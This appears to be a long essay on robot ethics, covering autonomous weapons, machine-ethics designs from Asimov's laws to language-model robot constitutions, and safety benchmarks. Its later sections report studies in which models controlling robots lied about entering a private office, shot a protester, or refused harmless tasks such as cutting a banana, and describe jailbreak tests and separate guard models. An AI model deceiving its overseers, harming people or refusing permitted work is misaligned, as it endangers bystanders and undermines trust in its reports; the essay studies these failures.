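
### Reasons to rank other problems higher

Someone who accepts every argument against autonomous weapons may still not put them first within roboethics, because states make the decisive choices. An engineer at a vacuum company can choose a less intrusive sensor this week, but she can't change Russia's position in Geneva. Brazil and its allies couldn't change it either, even with the support of most of the conference.

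Most robots are also civilian, with tens of millions in homes and factories. But the number of robots doesn't measure the harm they do, and the gap between civilian and military numbers is narrower than it looks. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. People pilot nearly all such drones, but manufacturers could make many of them more autonomous with new software and, in some cases, a better processor.

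Autonomous weapons are also less neglected than emotional dependence on robots. UN meetings have addressed them for more than a decade, and there is an international campaign about them. Another essay on dignity would probably add little. Research on verification might add more, since an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone has software for choosing its own targets.

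### Rules before entrenchment

Even so, states may soon lose the chance to limit autonomous weapons easily. Jamming could quickly make armies depend on autonomy. An army whose drones are being jammed has a reason to build drones that don't need a pilot. Once it has them, going back to piloted drones would mean losing more drones, so neither side in a war will want to give them up first. Factories, training and tactics then develop around the new weapons and make them harder to restrict, which is the problem described in the Collingridge dilemma.

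The ICRC's main precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995, before armies relied on them. The precedent is encouraging but not a very close match, because a blinding laser is a distinct device that armies could do without, while autonomy is a feature that would improve many weapons they already have.

The landmine treaty suggests that rules adopted after a weapon is in use can work too, but also that states can abandon them. After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel mines, willing states agreed on a treaty outside it in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European countries near Russia left the treaty because they thought they might need the mines. A majority of states could now write a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. It would bind only the states that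 joined, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

Governments have strong reasons to address autonomous weapons first. Mistakes would be lethal and hard to reverse, and the next two years of talks may be the last before many armies depend on these weapons. Because a treaty is hard to get, governments also have reason to look for other rules, such as limits on what their own forces buy and what their companies export.

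Concern about weapons shouldn't displace most robot makers' work on injuries or privacy, but makers do have to decide whether to allow their robots to be armed. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. A buyer can still bolt a gun to a robot dog, so a company that is serious about the pledge should also put the ban in its sales contracts and stop supplying parts and software to customers who break it.

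## How can a robot be built to take ethics into account?

A sales contract can forbid buyers to arm a robot dog, but the robot will still be able to carry a gun. Some engineers would rather build the restriction into the robot itself. Whether or not that is a good use of their time, they have come up with several designs since the early 2000s that work in quite different ways.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

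The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale for how much ethics a machine contains, and people in machine ethics still use it. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, counted software as robots, so some of his examples never move:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right amount without any principle about theft.
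- An explicit ethical agent identifies the ethically relevant facts of a situation, applies general principles to them and finds a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

A care robot that halts whenever someone comes within a meter is an implicit agent, because its designers did all the ethical thinking in advance. A robot that instead compares a patient's wish to be left alone with her risk of falling is an attempt at an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between the two may sometimes be a matter of degree. Most work in machine ethics aims at explicit agents. Nobody has a plausible plan for building a full one, but Moor thought the field could make progress without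 settling whether it is possible.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sort robot designs by where the ethics comes from. In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and program the robot to apply it to each case. In a bottom-up design, the robot learns its standards from examples or by trial and error, somewhat as a child does. A hybrid design combines the two. For instance, engineers might give the robot a fixed list of duties and have it learn from examples how to balance them.

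Top-down designs, which follow predefined rules, are easier to inspect, but their rules tend to be vague or to conflict. Bottom-up designs, which learn from examples, can handle cases that no rule-writer thought of, but they also pick up any faults in the examples, and it may be hard to find out what they have learned. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reverse these labels in *Machine Ethics*, calling training "top-down" and predefined rules "bottom-up".

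### Ranked rules

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, are the most famous top-down design. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or allow them to come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey orders, and the third requires it to protect itself. Earlier laws take priority over later ones.

Asimov's laws work as a series of filters. The robot lists the actions open to it and predicts the results of each. It discards the actions that break the first law, then those that break the second, then those that break the third, and carries out one of those left. If every action breaks the first law, no action is left, and the robot needs a further rule, such as doing the least harm, which Asimov's wording doesn't supply.

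The first law causes trouble even when there is only one person to consider. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that a surgical robot strictly following it might refuse a life-saving operation because cutting someone open injures them. The clause about inaction is also too broad. As Moor noted, it could oblige a household robot to leave home and travel the world preventing accidents, or to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

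*Runaround* is about a conflict between the second and third laws. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch a chemical from a pool on Mercury, but the pool is dangerous to it. The order was casual, and the builders had strengthened the third law because Speedy was expensive. If the order pulled the robot toward the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushed it away with a strength of 12 divided by its distance in meters, the two would balance at 3 meters. Speedy runs in circles at the balance point until a man puts himself in danger and the first law takes over.

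A strict ranking would have prevented the loop, since orders outrank self-preservation, but it would also have sent a valuable machine to its destruction over an order given without emphasis. Ranking rules strictly therefore produces extreme results, as with the care robot that straps a man into a chair to prevent a fall. If designers weigh the rules instead, they have to choose the weights well enough to avoid stalemates.

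Some researchers have built real robots that reason from explicit rules, though not Asimov's. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe one by Selmer Bringsjord's team that guards a prisoner of war and has to decide whether to hit back when he attacks. Its program specifies in formal logic which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory, and engineers can prove mathematically that it will follow these rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules are good or that the robot has correctly recognized an attack.

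### Duties learned from ethicists' judgments

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, tried to get the weights from experts. They started from W. D. Ross's theory that people have several prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. For medical decisions, they used the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

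To compare two actions, the Andersons' program subtracts one set of scores from the other. It then needs a principle to turn the three differences into a choice. To find one, the Andersons gave it cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and it searched for minimum differences that would reproduce all those answers. In their main medical example, four cases were enough to find a principle that also gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 possible cases. The principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or the loss of a major benefit.

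The Andersons built this principle into a medication-reminder system called EthEl, and in 2010 they demonstrated it on Nao, a small humanoid. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how long that harm takes to develop, how much good the dose does and how long before that benefit is lost. The scores then change over time. The robot reminds the patient first and, if she keeps refusing, eventually notifies the doctor.

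Suppose a woman refuses a heart pill. A robot could decide whether to notify her doctor by comparing the scores for notifying and waiting. It would notify the doctor if doing so scored at least 1 point better than waiting on avoiding harm, or at least 3 points better on doing good, provided that it scored no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.

| | Notify the doctor | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
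| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoiding harm, after 1 hour | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding harm, after 2 hours | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The doctor has said that missing the pill could do considerable harm, rated 2, after eight hours, so the harm grows by 0.25 points an hour. The difference is 0.5 after one hour, so the robot waits until it reaches 1 after two hours, then sends the message. If the pill were a vitamin, and skipping it did no harm while taking it did at most 1 point of good, the difference on doing good could never exceed 2, and the robot would leave her alone.

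This behavior is more sensible than a fixed alarm's, and anyone can trace how the robot arrived at it. But it depends heavily on the numbers people enter. If the doctor rates the possible harm as 1 instead of 2, the robot waits four hours. If someone decides that the woman's refusal is fully autonomous and raises the score for waiting from +1 to +2, the difference on autonomy becomes −3 and the robot never notifies anyone, however dangerous it is to miss the pill. That may be the right way to treat a competent adult, but it means someone must make the hardest judgment, whether she is thinking clearly this morning, before the robot calculates anything.

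The learning step fails if two cases have identical scores but ethicists judge them differently, because no set of minimum differences can reproduce both answers. The ethicists then have to add another duty or use a finer scale. They may also disagree with each other. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report a test of GenEth, the Andersons' later and more general program, in which five ethicists said whether they would have made the same choices. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 percent depending on the type of case, and was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The test can show that the principle is reasonable, but because it used written cases, it can't show that a robot can tell a considered refusal from a confused one.

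### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who has argued for lawful military robots, designed his ethical governor as a separate component between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The governor doesn't propose actions itself. Its name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which limits the engine's speed.

The governor first turns what the robot senses into statements, such as "the target is an armed vehicle" or "the target is within 50 meters of a hospital". It then checks these against two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, and obligations come from the orders for the mission. The robot may fire only if

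(no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies).

If the attack passes, the governor searches for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians while still achieving the military purpose. If no combination is acceptable, the robot does not fire. In one of Arkin's simulations, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. It has an obligation to attack them because they are legitimate targets, but it is also prohibited from attacking a cemetery, so it does not fire.

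This design makes inaction the default, which is an advantage for a weapon but suits some other robots less well. If a governor vetoes the next movement of a robot that is lifting a patient out of bed, the patient is left hanging in the air. The governor then needs a safe action to replace the one it blocked, a problem much like stopping a humanoid without letting it fall. A component that can only veto also can't make a robot go to anyone's aid.

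The governor depends on correct information about the world. If it needs eight facts and the robot gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right only about 85 percent of the time. Arkin's governor never ran on a real weapon, and Winfield, Michael and colleagues note that he didn't test the original on real robots. Arkin and his colleagues later put a governor in a robot that sits in on conversations between a patient and a health adviser. The robot detects how loudly the patient is speaking, whether he stands up to leave, and whether the adviser asks him to take a medicine. If the records show a bad reaction to that medicine, the robot warns the adviser. The team tried four such scenarios in a laboratory.

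### Winfield's consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield took a different approach, in which the robot predicts what will happen to people instead of classifying its own actions. His consequence engine is a simulator inside the robot. It contains a model of the robot, the people nearby and the surroundings, and it works in a loop:

1. It lists the moves the robot could make next.
2. It simulates each move a few seconds into the future.
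3. It rates how much danger each simulated future holds for the people and for the robot.
4. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot gets on with its task. Otherwise it chooses the move that leaves them least unsafe.

In 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena with a marked area that stood for a hole. One robot had the engine, and the others stood in for people who weren't looking where they were going. Suppose a fall into the hole has a danger rating of 10 and a gentle collision a rating of 4. When another robot rolls toward the hole, most of the first robot's possible moves lead to a simulated fall by the other robot. Moving into its path leads only to a simulated collision, so the first robot leaves its own route and blocks the way. It did this successfully when one other robot was in danger.

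The researchers then sent two robots toward the hole at once. In 14 of 33 runs, the robot with the engine saved neither. In most of the other runs it saved one, and occasionally it saved both. It failed because the engine ran again about twice a second with no record of its previous choice. When the two rescues were almost equally good, tiny changes in position could change which one looked better, so the robot turned back and forth while the other two kept moving.

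A human in the same position would probably choose one person to rescue and run. Engineers could get a similar result by giving a small bonus to the rescue already under way, so that the robot switches only when another rescue is clearly better. The bonus would have to be small because the person the robot is heading for may notice the hole and stop, and the robot would then need to switch to someone else.

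The robots in danger moved in simple ways that the simulator could forecast, which made the experiment easier. Real pedestrians are less predictable and may, for example, stop to answer the phone. An engine that predicts people's movements badly may push someone away from a hole she was about to step around. One that simulates only a few seconds ahead can't account for harms such as loneliness, which take months to develop.

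In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls the robot he built an "ethical zombie" because fixed rules compel its choices and it can't justify them afterward. He still classes it as an explicit agent in Moor's scheme, since it models and evaluates the consequences of its actions. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him he could claim that it attends to "one kind of moral consideration", which is more modest and seems more accurate. Some critics say such robots merely have extra safety features. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply that when a passer-by stops a child from walking into a hole, the act is moral as well as safe, because the passer-by intends to protect her. They accept that robots have no intentions and attribute the intention to the designers. By that standard, though, the designer of a good railing has also built an ethical machine, so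 the reply does little to separate explicit agents from implicit ones.

### Written constitutions for robots

For decades, roboticists could dismiss Asimov's laws as impractical. Sermanet and colleagues recall one objection from 2009, that the laws are in English and "how the heck do you program that?" Large language models have largely removed this obstacle because they can apply a rule written in English to a described situation.

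Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce motor commands. A second model often does the planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an "embodied reasoning" model monitors the room, breaks a task into steps and calls on the vision-language-action model to carry them out. A robot like this gets its values mostly from training, so its design is bottom-up.

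A robot constitution adds a top-down part. It is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put in front of every request to the model. Before the robot acts, the model answers a question such as whether the instruction breaks the constitution, given what the camera shows. Sermanet and colleagues had the models write most of the rules themselves:

1. Start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, and have a model suggest an addition that would make it dangerous, such as a chainsaw on the table.
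2. Have an image generator add it.
3. Have the model write good and bad instructions for the new scene, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
4. Merge thousands of these rules into a shorter list.
5. Have a model invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat.

People can read and change a constitution, which they can't do with a model's numerical weights. The model still has to interpret the rules, however. In live demonstrations, it flagged cutting a banana as unacceptable because its constitution protected fragile items, and cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Rules can also conflict, and if the constitution doesn't rank them, the model has to determine which takes priority.

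### What the ASIMOV scores measure

To test constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues released the ASIMOV benchmark, which has questions based on altered images, injury reports from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas. A typical question describes a scene and an instruction and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. They compared 339 constitutions on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the "adversary" runs, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but keep following its constitution.

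| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

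The main result is the 84.3 percent in the last row, compared with 58.6 percent with no constitution. Most of this gain comes from the adversary runs. In normal use, the longest constitution beat having none by only about four points, and a two-line constitution did slightly better than the longest. The longest is about the length of a short novel, so few people would read it before approving it. Amendments were meant to fix faults such as the surgery case, but they didn't always help. Asimov's laws scored lower after ten amendments than before.

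The adversary runs are also milder than a real attack, because the model is told to keep obeying its constitution, and a real attacker wouldn't tell it that. They still support the narrower conclusion that specific rules are harder to misread than general ones. A model with inverted values can twist "do what a good person would do" more easily than "do not leave the fenced area".

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions treats all mistakes alike, so a robot that refuses to cut a banana is penalized as much as one that agrees to cut a hand. The test also doesn't require robots to move. A robot could correctly answer that a knife shouldn't go near a toddler and still fail to detect a toddler nearby.

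### Later benchmarks and the Gemini Robotics reports

Google DeepMind has tested its own robot models on the ASIMOV benchmark and its successors. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its first technical report on these models, found that a model adapted for robots and the general model it came from performed similarly on ASIMOV. This suggests that the robot model's ability to recognize danger came mostly from general training.

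The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more of what a robot would need. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) ask models to judge how serious an injury would be, to respect the limits of a particular robot body, and to watch a video and name the last moment at which someone could have prevented the accident. Models found it hardest to respect the robot's limits. When they had to combine those limits with physics and an image, every model broke the stated constraint at least 30 percent of the time. According to *ARC* (2026), the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

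With Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses to make unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, predicts correctly whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. These are closer to the decisions a working robot has to make. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists what is still missing, including faults and disturbances that occur at a set moment while the robot is working.

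Timing matters a great deal when a robot works near people. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it only once the area was clear. On a general test of finding when an event happens in a video, the model's answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at a normal 1.4 meters per second covers about 1.3 meters in that time.

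Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls the stopping feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, such as in health care or transportation. That rules out many of the situations machine ethics researchers designed their systems for, including the medication reminder if a missed dose could injure someone.

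In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5 to test whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behavior. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the company's figure of 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. This is a good score against a single attempt, but if each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

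### When the models control a body

Other researchers have found that language models behave much worse when they control robots than question-and-answer tests would suggest. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. When the situations were described in text, the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these results don't estimate how often a household robot would do this. Comparing the text and simulated versions is still informative, because only the form of the situation changed.

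They found that in 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. Moor thought the best evidence of a robot's competence would be good justifications for its decisions, but a model that speaks fluently can give a persuasive but false account, so evaluators need the robot's logs as well as its explanations.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a similar result from a test on real hardware. The group Robocurve gave three models control of two-armed robots and ordered them to perform five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals were by one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task in all 20 of its attempts, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. This looks more like a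 reaction to one recognizable kind of request than a general principle against hurting people.

Models also differ in ways that their makers may not have intended. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in control of a simulated armed delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Shooting the protester is plainly wrong, but the beating creates a conflict within Asimov's first law, which forbids the robot both to injure the attacker and to stand by while he injures someone else. No one gave the models a rule for resolving this conflict, so each acted according to its training.

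### Checks outside the model

These results make Arkin's idea of a separate governor look more useful than it did when robots followed fixed programs. Engineers who want a model to respect a limit can tell it about the limit, or put a check that it can't override between the model and the motors. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compares these two approaches for a crew of robots directed by a language model. The model's plans became much more realistic when it was told which skills the robots had. But versions without an enforced check still sent the robots commands they should have held back (a false dispatch rate of 23 percent) and blocked none of the eight faults the researchers had planted. The version with an enforced check blocked all eight and stopped nothing it should have allowed.

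Because eight is a small number, the true success rate could be as low as about 68 percent. The faults were also technical, such as commands that didn't fit the state of the equipment, and a program can check those against a list. It is much harder to write a check for whether a joke would humiliate someone, and the program would probably have to use another model.

Sermanet and colleagues propose adding a second, protected model that examines each command from the main one. They tested it on seven driving situations in which attackers had already tricked the main model into commands such as running into a pedestrian. With the best constitutions, or sets of written rules, the second model caught all seven. It also caught all seven without a constitution when it was asked to reason step by step and warned about tricks. The independent check may therefore have helped as much as the written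 rules, though seven situations are too few to be sure.

*LEASH* (2026) describes a design in which the planning model and the three checks around it share one written policy. This keeps the parts from working against each other. But if the policy leaves something out, such as what to do about a guest who never agreed to the robot's presence, all three checks may miss the problem.

| Framework | Source of values | Transparency | Evidence on real robots |
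|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules | Designers write and order them | High, and engineers can prove that a robot follows formal rules | A few laboratory demonstrations, none of Asimov's full laws |
| Prima facie duties | Designers choose the duties, and ethicists' judgments set the balance | High once someone has entered the scores | A small demonstration on Nao |
| Ethical governor | Law, orders or house rules | High for the rules, lower for the perception behind them | The original only in simulation, a health care version in four laboratory scenarios |
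| Consequence engine | Designers rate the dangers | High, since engineers can replay each simulation | Saved one robot from a hole, but saved neither of two in 14 of 33 runs |
| Language model with a constitution | Training, plus rules written by people or models | The rules are readable, the model's use of them much less so | Mostly question-and-answer tests, and models controlling real arms rarely refused hazardous orders |

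The older designs are easier to understand because they do little. The consequence engine handles one kind of danger, and the medication reminder uses three duties and a clock. Language models can recognize thousands of situations their designers never listed, but nobody can yet predict reliably which ones they will get wrong. An engineer building a medication robot today could reasonably combine these approaches. A language model would talk to the patient, a short set of scored duties would determine when to call the doctor, and a governor would keep the arm from moving too fast or handing out a second dose. The engineer would still have to decide what the robot does when a patient says she has already taken the pill but the dispenser's record shows that she hasn't.

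## Is building ethical machines itself a priority?

Supporters of machine ethics expect robots to face more and more cases like the disputed pill, and want engineers to build robots that can resolve them without help. Critics think ordinary safety features, or calling a nurse, would usually work better. Few engineers can do either job well, so the two sides are partly arguing about what those engineers should work on.

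### The case for ethical machines

The argument for machine ethics starts from three premises. Robots already do work that can help or harm people, such as driving them around and lifting them out of bed. A person can't approve every action, since a car going 30 miles an hour covers about 27 meters in the two seconds a remote operator might need to understand the situation. And fixed safety limits don't cover every case. A rule that a delivery robot must stop whenever it is unsure usually works well, but it could make the robot block an ambulance.

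The premises are true, but they don't show that the robot has to reason about ethics. Its makers could add a rule about sirens or keep it off main roads. The case for machine ethics depends on there being too many exceptions for engineers to handle one at a time.

### Seven reasons, examined

Much of the later debate responds to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about more than safety, without a person's input at the time. They reject seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building one, and call for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan answered them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

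The first reason given for building ethical machines is that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, just as a therapy dog works with frail people without being expected to reason about ethics. Several machine ethicists responded in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Alan Winfield, who built the consequence engine, agreed that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable. Fabio Fossa disagreed, arguing that if a job requires moral judgment when a person does it, fully automating the job hands that judgment to the machine.

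Fossa's argument is often right, but redesigning a job can remove the need for judgment. Elevator operators once had to decide whether to hold the door for someone running toward it, and now a sensor and a button replace that decision. People also choose whether to automate a job at all. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compare artificial moral agents to landmines, which nobody has to use merely because they exist. They were wrong to suggest that commercial pressure for driverless cars was fading, but regulators still decide whether to license the cars. The claim that ethical machines are inevitable is therefore a poor reason to build them.

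Another reason to build ethical machines is that robots are becoming too complex for their makers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where unpredictable machines work. AlphaGo's surprising moves are acceptable because the program can only play the board game Go. Robbins later called a similar approach "envelopment". A dishwasher works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might hit someone. Formosa and Ryan object that enveloping driverless cars would mean roads without pedestrians or cyclists, which would confine the cars to a few places and leave human drivers, who are more dangerous, everywhere else. Both sides have a point, since Waymo limits where its cars go but doesn't clear those streets of people, which reduces surprises without eliminating them.

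The two sides nearly agree about public trust. The critics think it is inconsistent to ask people to trust a machine while calling it unpredictable. Formosa and Ryan accept that ethical reasoning could make a robot less trustworthy, for instance if it deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust doesn't favor either side.

Supporters also hope that ethical machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. To show how hard it is to say what the right behavior would be, the critics describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breath-test lock stops it from starting. Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine able to take the violence into account would do better than a simple lock, which can't. A simpler remedy might be an override button that starts the car and calls the police.

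The most ambitious reason to build ethical machines is that they could become better moral reasoners than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes we know the moral truth well enough to judge the machines' reasoning, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a driver about to crash acts on instinct, whereas a computer has time to take moral considerations into account, which they think is better whether or not there are objective moral truths. But a computer that weighs those considerations badly may do worse than instinct, and every car with the same software would repeat the mistake. The loss of skill is a serious worry if people delegate many moral decisions, but much less so if a robot only decides when to call a doctor.

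Finally, building such machines might teach people about morality. The critics think psychology would teach more, since people don't reason by applying ethical theories. But Formosa and Ryan point out that the Andersons' program found a principle that medical ethicists seemed to follow but had never stated. This is a good reason for research, which the moratorium would still allow because it applies only to sales. Winfield also builds ethical robots to find out whether moral behavior can be modeled on a computer, but he doubts that using them in the real world would be wise.

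### Is a safe machine enough?

The remaining reason, preventing harm, is the most important. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that it is a reason to build safe machines, not moral ones. A blade guard, for example, makes a lawn mower safer without requiring it to reason about ethics. Calling a robot "moral" may also lead people to believe that it cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. They identify three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

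- The robot could prevent harm by acting, as when someone falls into a river.
- Protecting one person endangers another, as when a hospital robot has too little medicine to go around.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her pills.

These cases survive the critique, but they show only that somebody has to make a moral judgment. The robot may only have to follow the hospital's policy, as in Asaro's epidemic example. Formosa and Ryan allow for this by limiting their claim to cases where leaving the judgment to people is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. "Too inefficient" is a dangerously loose condition, since a company may consider human judgment inefficient whenever it costs money.

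Keith Miller and colleagues made the related objection that Winfield's robot, which dithered between two rescues, needed to be more capable, not more ethical. They seem right about that robot, but Formosa and Ryan are also right that no amount of capability helps when a robot really can save only one person.

Some of the later debate is about whether "moral" is the right word for these machines. Sison and Redín argue that a machine following an algorithm can't choose its own goals and so can't be a moral agent, though they agree with Formosa and Ryan that people should judge machines by context. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that weak definitions of machine ethics credit too many things with having an ethics, while strong ones may describe machines that don't exist. These objections to the name are fair, but a care home still has to decide what its robot does when someone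 refuses a pill.

Few scholars take a firm side on whether to build ethical machines. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published from 2017 to 2024. Only Formosa and Ryan's openly advocated developing such machines, while two were opposed and seven were neutral. A single reviewer found the papers by following citations, so these counts are only a rough guide to opinion.

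The proposed moratorium on robots advertised as having ethical skills is outdated. In 2019 Winfield could write that no robot in real-world use reasoned explicitly about ethics, but companies now run robots on language models that can answer moral questions. The moratorium would miss any of these robots whose makers don't advertise such skills. Testing how the robots behave would protect people better.

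### Limited tasks before general reasoning

In 2006, Asaro advised solving the real problems of robots with limited tasks before attempting general moral reasoning. He saw moral ability in robots as a continuum from machines with no moral significance to full moral agents, with many useful systems in between. Engineers can therefore make progress without building anything close to a human conscience.

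Limited tasks are also easier to test. The Andersons could list all 18 possible cases for their medical principle, but a robot that runs errands could face too many situations to list.

In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen suggests letting robots make limited ethical choices within a safe design, with safety always taking priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering because her independence matters, but takes back control if she is about to hit someone. This works well when the danger is a collision, but the designers still have to decide how much risk to herself the user may accept.

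Erica Neely, another contributor to that paper, argues that general-purpose machines will probably need moral reasoning because they will be used in such varied situations. A humanoid robot sold to do any household chore is one example. Its maker can still follow Asaro's advice by limiting it to laundry and dishes for the first year, even if its model could attempt much more.

### Forty million answers to the trolley problem

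In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for driverless cars, a car can't avoid hitting someone, and the question is whom it should hit. This version is a good test of whether machine ethics directs attention to the right problems, partly because Formosa and Ryan rely on it so heavily.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game in ten languages to ask the public how a car should act in an accident. Each session showed 13 accidents in which the car had to either stay on course or swerve, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The experiment collected 39.61 million decisions from more than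 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

"The Moral Machine experiment" estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so players chose the younger side about three times in four. Among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey, no difference in age, education, sex, income, politics or religion reversed a preference.

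Preferences differed more between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 players, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally.

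The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations. Even a perfect survey would only measure what people prefer, which doesn't settle what a car should do. The players also favored executives over homeless people, a preference that no regulator should write into a rule. In 2017 a German government commission said that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash when a car that gives children no special status kills a child, though they don't say that governments must follow the public.

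### Why the dilemma is a poor guide for engineers

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to hit are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. To face one, a car would have to know that a crash was certain, identify everyone it might hit, and still have enough control to choose between them. Such a car could usually have braked earlier.

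Awad and colleagues concede that nobody knows how often the dilemmas occur, but say society needs to agree on an answer however rare they are. Rare dilemmas still need a rule, but their rarity affects how much work the rule deserves. Even if every serious crash in Waymo's own figures had been a dilemma, its cars would have faced one only about every 70 million miles. The 2023 Cruise crash did not involve a dilemma.

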